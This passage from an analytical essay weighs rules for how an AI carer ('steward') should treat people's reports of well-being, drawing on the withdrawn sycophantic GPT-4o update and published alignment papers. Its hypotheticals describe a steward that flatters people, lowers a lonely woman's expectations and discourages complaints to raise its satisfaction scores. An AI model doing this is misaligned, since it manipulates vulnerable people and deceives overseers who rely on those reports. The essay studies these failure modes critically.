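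Ruth's complaints are therefore more informative to the steward than her praise. If the steward wrote to her sister in her name and the sister was hurt, Ruth would probably find out and object. If it misled her into thinking her sister was tired of her, she might feel grateful for its company and tell it on Sunday that she was content. An inspector could check that belief against the telephone records, but a change in what she values would be much harder to detect, because it would not show up in those records or in her own report.

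### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then talked to. The new version, which had been trained partly on users' approval, flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Within days, after a public backlash, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May 2025. During training, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and said that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers. A small number of users had tried the new version before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour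 felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the measurements looked good.

OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and it gave no figures that would let others work out how much the ratings contributed. It had changed several things at once and described the ratings as one likely factor. The account is still valuable because it describes a complete loop in a product with hundreds of millions of users. People approved of agreeable answers, the company trained the model on their approval, and the model became more agreeable. The usage records from Claude and the trials of sycophantic chatbots each show only part of that loop.

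The complaints that exposed the problem also came from users, so they were testimony too. Thumbs-up ratings had shown whether users liked a reply, but in their own words they could say that the chatbot had changed, that it praised everything, and that they no longer believed it. They could also compare it with the previous week's version and with replies that other people were posting. Ruth would have more difficulty. Her steward might become more flattering over several years instead of overnight, and she couldn't compare it with anyone else's steward unless someone arranged for her to do so.

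## Candidate rules of deference tested on the same four cases

OpenAI withdrew its flattering model after users complained. The developers of a steward would have to decide in advance how it should respond to complaints, praise and silence. Each rule they might choose looks sensible for some people and fails others, so it helps to try them all on the same few people.

### Four people and five rules

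Nadia and Joan, from the formal example, both rate their lives at 8, though their lives would rate 3 by their old standards. Nadia has been paralysed for five years and has since found new work, made friends and taken up painting. Joan is lonely, and says 8 only because her steward taught her to expect less. Helen says every Sunday that she is miserable, but her steward's model, which draws on her sleep, appetite and visitors, gives a 90 per cent chance that she is doing well. Olive has advanced dementia and no longer speaks or answers questions, but she grimaces when carers turn her in bed. The test assumes that Nadia is doing well, that Joan is not, and that nobody yet knows whether Helen or Olive is.

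The *final rule* is final deference, and the *defeater rule* is presumptive deference, under which only independent evidence can defeat a report. Under the *complaints rule*, the steward must act on a complaint but may never treat contentment as permission to take options away. Under the *floor rule*, the steward guarantees everyone certain things and defers to reports about the rest. The *outsider rule* uses reports collected by people the steward doesn't control, records baselines early, and doesn't reward the steward for high scores.

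Yancey defends the defeater rule as a rule about what to believe, and Barnes's demand for independent evidence supports it. Charlton's activists come close to the final rule when they say they know what is best for themselves, though their main demand was for control. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities resembles the floor rule, but it concerns what a society owes people. The complaints rule and the outsider rule are constructed here from safeguards that lawyers and researchers have defended separately.

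### Taking the report as final

The final rule serves Nadia well, because nobody can use her old opinion of paralysis against her. It also serves Helen fairly well. Her steward has to accept that she is miserable even though she sleeps soundly and had three visitors last week, but it must still find out what she wants changed.

The final rule gives Joan no protection and makes her a tempting target, because once her steward has brought her to say 8, no one may question what it did. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, call this danger "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape what people want and perceive, and so earns short-term rewards at the expense of their long-term well-being. The term extends an older idea, illustrated by a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess.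 An AI that nudges people towards preferences that are easier to fulfil does much the same. Kirk and colleagues think the problem may be most worrying when neither the AI nor the user intends it, because there is then no attacker to guard against.

The rule gives no instruction for Olive. If a steward predicted what she would say and treated the prediction as final, the steward's own model would have final authority, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

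### Accepting the report unless evidence defeats it

Under the defeater rule, Nadia's 8 stands, because the standard she held before her injury is only an opinion about lives like hers. Helen's report also stands if the designers have excluded the steward's general estimate from the list of defeaters. The steward has no report from Olive to presume correct, so it has to rely on other evidence from the start.

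Joan's 8 should not receive deference, but somebody has to produce the evidence against it. The evidence is months of conversations in which her steward told her about people worse off than she is, and the steward keeps the record. The law on undue influence suggests requiring the company to show that the steward did not cause her answer.

Designers would still have to say which kinds of influence disqualify a report. *Constructive Alignment* offers a starting point. It would let an AI pursue a person's well-being only within five limits on how it changes her. One is the reflective endorsement test, which a steward can pass by teaching someone to dislike what she lacks. Three others limit conflict among her preferences, how far the AI moves them, and errors in the factual beliefs behind them. The fifth requires the AI to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

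Joan's steward would easily satisfy the limit on inner conflict. She used to want company and go without it, and now she hardly wants it, so her daily life matches her short-term wants more closely. The steward might fail the limit on factual errors. Every story it told her was true, but together they led her to underestimate how much company people in her position usually have. The limit would work only if the designers had thought to measure that belief.

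The limit on influence compares a person's preferences under the AI with those she would have had under a baseline policy, and adds up the gap over time. If Joan's standard stays 2 points from the baseline for 52 weekly measurements, that adds 104 points toward the steward's limit. A second formula is meant to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it caps the size of the gap at each moment. It would therefore allow a sudden change that stayed below the cap and forbid a gradual one that eventually passed it.

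Neither formula considers whether the change was good for the person. If a steward had helped Nadia find new work and new friends after her injury, it might have exceeded the same budget. Much therefore depends on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system. If the baseline for a steward were a good human carer, Joan's steward would fail and Nadia's would probably pass, because such a carer would have changed Nadia in similar ways. But the result would then depend mostly on the designers' idea of a good carer.

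The five limits come from the paper, although its term for them, "meta-preferences", suggests that people set them for themselves. Joan could have set one by telling her steward on its first day never to talk her into wanting less. The paper says that its limits are not uniquely correct, and it leaves open how much conflict or influence to tolerate. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where existing preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction.

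### Letting complaints bind the steward

Under the complaints rule, Helen's steward must act whatever its model's output. It must look for the cause of her misery, offer changes, and bring in someone from outside if she keeps saying she is miserable. If she said she was content, the steward could leave things as they were, but it could not use her answer to justify cutting her carers' hours or her right to change stewards. The rule treats the two answers so differently because pressure to sound happy distorts them in different ways.

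Suppose a steward looks after 100 people, 30 of whom are badly off. At first the people have no reason to hide anything. Then the company starts judging the steward by how many people say they are content, and the steward learns to make complaining tiresome.

| Average per 100 people | Without pressure | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Badly off and say they are content | 12 (40% of 30) | 27 (90% of 30) |
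| Doing well and say they are content | 66.5 (95% of 70) | 69.3 (99% of 70) |
| Badly off and complain | 18 | 3 |
| Doing well and complain | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood ratio of contentment | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Likelihood ratio of complaint | 12 | 10 |

Without pressure, people who are doing well say they are content about 2.4 times as often as people who are badly off (0.95/0.40). Under pressure, this likelihood ratio falls to 1.1 (0.99/0.90). Of those who say they are content under pressure, 28 per cent are badly off, compared with 30 per cent of the whole group, so the steward learns almost nothing from the answer. A complaint is still strong evidence that someone is badly off. The badly off complain 12 times as often as the others without pressure and 10 times as often with it, and in both conditions more than four in five of those who complain are badly off.

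But only 3 of the 30 badly off people now complain, down from 18. The rule protects those 3, but for the other 27 it only stops the steward from using their contentment as a reason to take more from them. It doesn't require the steward to improve their already bad lives.

The example also assumes that pressure silences minor grumbles as well as serious complaints. If people who were doing well kept complaining at the old rate of 5 per cent, while only 10 per cent of the badly off dared to, the ratio would fall to 2 and fewer than half of the complaints would come from people who were badly off. The ratio would also fall to 2 without any pressure if people learned that complaining brought extra help and 30 per cent of those doing well complained for that reason.

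A fall in complaints can be a warning to anyone who knows the earlier rate. Here, complaints fall from 21.5 to 3.7 per 100 people. If people still reported as they did at first, there would be 5 complaints per 100 even if everyone were doing well. Among 100 people, the difference between 3.7 and 5 could easily be chance. But if a company serving 10,000 people received 370 complaints, when even the best possible care should have produced about 500, it would have good reason to suspect that people were holding back.

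The same figures show what Helen gains from a binding rule. In her steward's model, the odds that she is badly off are 1 to 9. If the model does not already take her complaints into account, a ratio of 12 raises the odds to 12 to 9, or 57 per cent, and a steward that merely weighed the evidence would take her seriously. But if the model had given a 99 per cent chance that she was fine, her complaint would raise the chance that she was badly off to only 11 per cent, and the steward might carry on as before. The complaints rule makes it act in both cases. Some of its inquiries will be unnecessary, but an unnecessary inquiry usually does far less harm than years of ignored misery.

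Nadia keeps everything she has. Joan keeps whatever company the steward has not yet taken away, but the steward doesn't have to restore the rest because she doesn't complain. Olive doesn't complain in words, but the designers could count her grimace as a complaint. Her carers would then have to find out whether turning her hurts, even if she shows no distress for the rest of the day.

People also need certain skills to complain, and those skills can fade. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) describes caring about things as a set of skills, one of which is turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words that other people can act on. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women name their mistreatment at work and organise. A steward that drafted all of Joan's messages might leave her free to complain but less able to work out what her complaint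 was.

Rousse would therefore ask whether any AI system supports or replaces people's own efforts to put their concerns into words. Rousse would also ask whether it leaves them open to unexpected things that might matter to them, helps them commit themselves without certainty, and strengthens the ways they make and keep promises to one another. For the complaints rule, this suggests that preserving Joan's options should include keeping her able to use them, since a bus pass is of little use to someone who has forgotten how to plan a journey.

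A steward that took this advice too far could become a tiresome teacher. Rousse agrees with the writer Brian Christian that carers often act against a person's immediate preferences for the sake of her flourishing. If Helen said that her steward's budgeting lessons were part of what made her miserable, the complaints rule would require it to stop, while the aim of building her capacities might lead it to continue. The advice is also of little use to Olive, who can no longer recover the skills it is meant to protect.

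### Guaranteeing a floor and deferring above it

Of the five rules, only the floor rule gives Olive's steward a direct instruction. If the floor includes pain relief, enough food, medical treatment and human company, Olive should have them without having to ask. Joan should have company too, or at least a standing offer of it that her steward may not withdraw on the grounds that she says she is content. Helen may already have everything on the list. Her steward then has to defer to her about the rest of her life, and must not conclude that someone who has reached the floor has nothing to be miserable about. Nadia is at risk only if the designers add something like walking to the list, as Nussbaum once did with the five senses.

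Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, defend a different kind of floor, which governs how an AI behaves. The AI should aim at competence, meaning that it solves people's problems, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. They reject people's approval as the target because people tend to reward agreement more than correction. But they also note that an AI judged only by outcomes would discover useful lies, since overstating confidence in a treatment can make patients stick to it. They therefore make honesty a strict limit. A steward could not tell Nadia that a gallery admired her work just to keep her painting, however much good the lie did her.

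Their limit is harder to apply to Joan. Kazeev and Phan allow an AI, like an honest clinician, to choose what to emphasise and when to say it. Joan's steward could claim that it did only this, because all its stories were true. But their definition of honesty also rules out strategically incomplete statements made to win approval. The steward would have broken that rule if it picked the stories to raise her score, so an inspector would have to establish why it picked them.

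Critics may say that any such floor just presents one culture's values as universal. Kazeev and Phan reply that each of their requirements has an external benchmark. Accuracy, for example, can be checked against reality, and honesty against what the AI's own probabilities imply. A welfare floor has weaker support of this kind. A nurse can weigh Olive to see if she is eating enough, but no measurement can show how many visitors Joan needs in a week. Kazeev and Phan leave questions without such a benchmark open to legitimate disagreement. If a welfare floor followed the same principle, it might not include company, in which case the AI would defer to Joan's 8 after all.

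Another approach is set out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, where Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI should follow norms suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. Developers would then treat the preferences they collect from people as evidence of what matters rather than as the target itself. A general assistant's role might include admitting uncertainty about what a person values, not pretending that one of two hard options is clearly better, and letting her values develop without manipulating them.

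This goes further than giving people better information. Some preferences would change if people knew more, but Tan and colleagues point out that a preference adapted to an oppressive environment may not come from ignorance. Joan might read an accurate account of how other people live and still not want visitors. A steward would have violated the norms of a good assistant by lowering her expectations, whatever she now prefers. But Tan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to separate legitimate changes in people's values from illegitimate ones.

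Kazeev and Phan object that negotiation can endorse bad values if the negotiators hold them. Families who think a disabled relative doesn't need outings might agree on a very low standard of care. Stewardship adds another difficulty, because Joan would be one of the negotiators, and she would now sincerely argue that people need little company. Olive couldn't argue for anything without a representative. But a list that designers set alone has no protection against their blind spots.

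### Aiming higher than the floor

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to aim for much more than a minimum and actively support flourishing, which includes health, satisfaction with life, purpose, character and close relationships. They compare work on AI safety with a psychology that studies only illness. They warn that a system built to support flourishing could become paternalistic if it had hidden ideas about the good life and pushed people towards them, so they propose that people choose the goals themselves. Helen might authorise her steward to press her to see friends even on days when she says no, and the pressure would then serve her own aim.

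Laukkonen and colleagues contrast this "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. The distinction works for Helen and Nadia, who can both say what they want from a steward and change their minds later. For Joan, it matters when she consented. If, before her steward began to influence her, she authorised it to seek out company for her, that instruction counts for more than her present wish to be left alone. Consent she gives now to having her life kept quiet is no more reliable than the 8 she reports. Olive can give no new instructions, and her old ones would raise the same dispute as Margo's.

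The other ambitious proposal is to judge AI systems by their effects over months and years. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that developers rely too much on what users like in the moment, and propose that they attend to four areas: thinking skills, relationships, emotions, and a person's sense of identity and control. This would be an improvement in Joan's case if it led someone to count her friendships, but not if the developers only asked for her rating later, because she would still say 8.

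Denton and colleagues describe something similar in the systems that recommend videos and posts. After criticism for chasing clicks, platforms began to aim at long-term value, but they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the product. Joan's steward does very well by that measure. Better measures, such as diaries and studies that follow the same people for years, are expensive and hard to run on a large scale. Their results are also hard to attribute to an AI, because so much else happens to people in the meantime. Denton and colleagues accept that long-term aims also raise the question of paternalism, because people and cultures differ over what a good life is.

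### Having outsiders collect the reports

The outsider rule is meant to keep reports reliable, and leaves open how much authority a reliable report should have. If it were combined with presumptive deference, someone the steward didn't choose would visit each person and ask her privately how she is. If people spoke as freely to the visitor as they did before the pressure began, 18 of the 30 badly off people in the example would complain instead of 3. They would speak that freely only if they trusted the visitor and believed the steward couldn't find out who had complained.

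The visitor could ask Helen what is wrong without the steward choosing the questions, and the company could not quietly discard her answer. Joan would give the visitor the same sincere 8 that she gives her steward, so privacy alone would not help her and she would need the early baseline. Before a steward started work, an outsider could ask her to rate her own life and a few short descriptions of other people's lives, including that of a woman who sees nobody from Monday to Friday. If Joan gave that woman's life a 3 at the start and an 8 two years later, her standard would have changed.

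Nadia would show a similar change if someone had asked her, before her injury, to rate a life without climbing. The baseline therefore only identifies whose history to examine, and the histories then distinguish the two women's cases, as in the formal example. Nobody could record such a baseline for Ines.

Removing the reward for high scores would take away the most obvious motive for changing people like Joan. A steward could still change people by accident, as may have happened with the flattering chatbot whose users became less satisfied with their friends. A steward with a tight budget might also prefer people who expect little, because they are cheaper to look after. Kirk and colleagues call for systems that make effects on users' psychology visible, to flag problems early and help people recognise patterns they would reject if they knew about them. Joan could then object to what had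 happened to her, if she still wanted to.

Olive can't answer the visitor either, but the visitor could watch her while carers turn her, check whether she has had pain relief, and talk to relatives the steward never contacts. This would produce a proxy rating with the usual errors, but it would come from someone other than the steward being judged.

### The results side by side

| Rule | Nadia, content after long paralysis | Joan, content after her steward lowered her expectations | Helen, miserable although the model says she is fine | Olive, unable to report |
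|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | Believes her | Leaves her lonely and protects the steward | Believes her, without saying what to change | Gives no guidance |
| Defeater | Believes her | Helps if someone can prove the influence or the company has to disprove it | Believes her unless specific evidence appears | Falls back on other evidence |
| Complaints | Leaves her life and options intact | Prevents further losses but restores nothing | Makes the steward act | Helps if signs of distress count as complaints |
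| Floor | Believes her, unless the list demands abilities she lacks | Keeps company on offer if the list includes it | Believes her about everything above the floor | Guarantees basic care |
| Outsider | Believes her after checking how her standard changed | Can expose the change if a baseline exists | Gets her complaint past the steward | Provides an independent observer |

Designers could combine these rules, but the rules can conflict. Suppose Helen has diabetes and says that her daily insulin injections are making her miserable. Under the floor rule, the steward must provide the insulin, and under the complaints rule, it must act on her complaint. The two are compatible if the floor guarantees only that treatment is available. The steward can then look for a less unpleasant treatment, explain what would happen without treatment, and keep the insulin available while Helen decides. If the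 floor requires her to accept the insulin, the steward would be overriding a competent adult's refusal.
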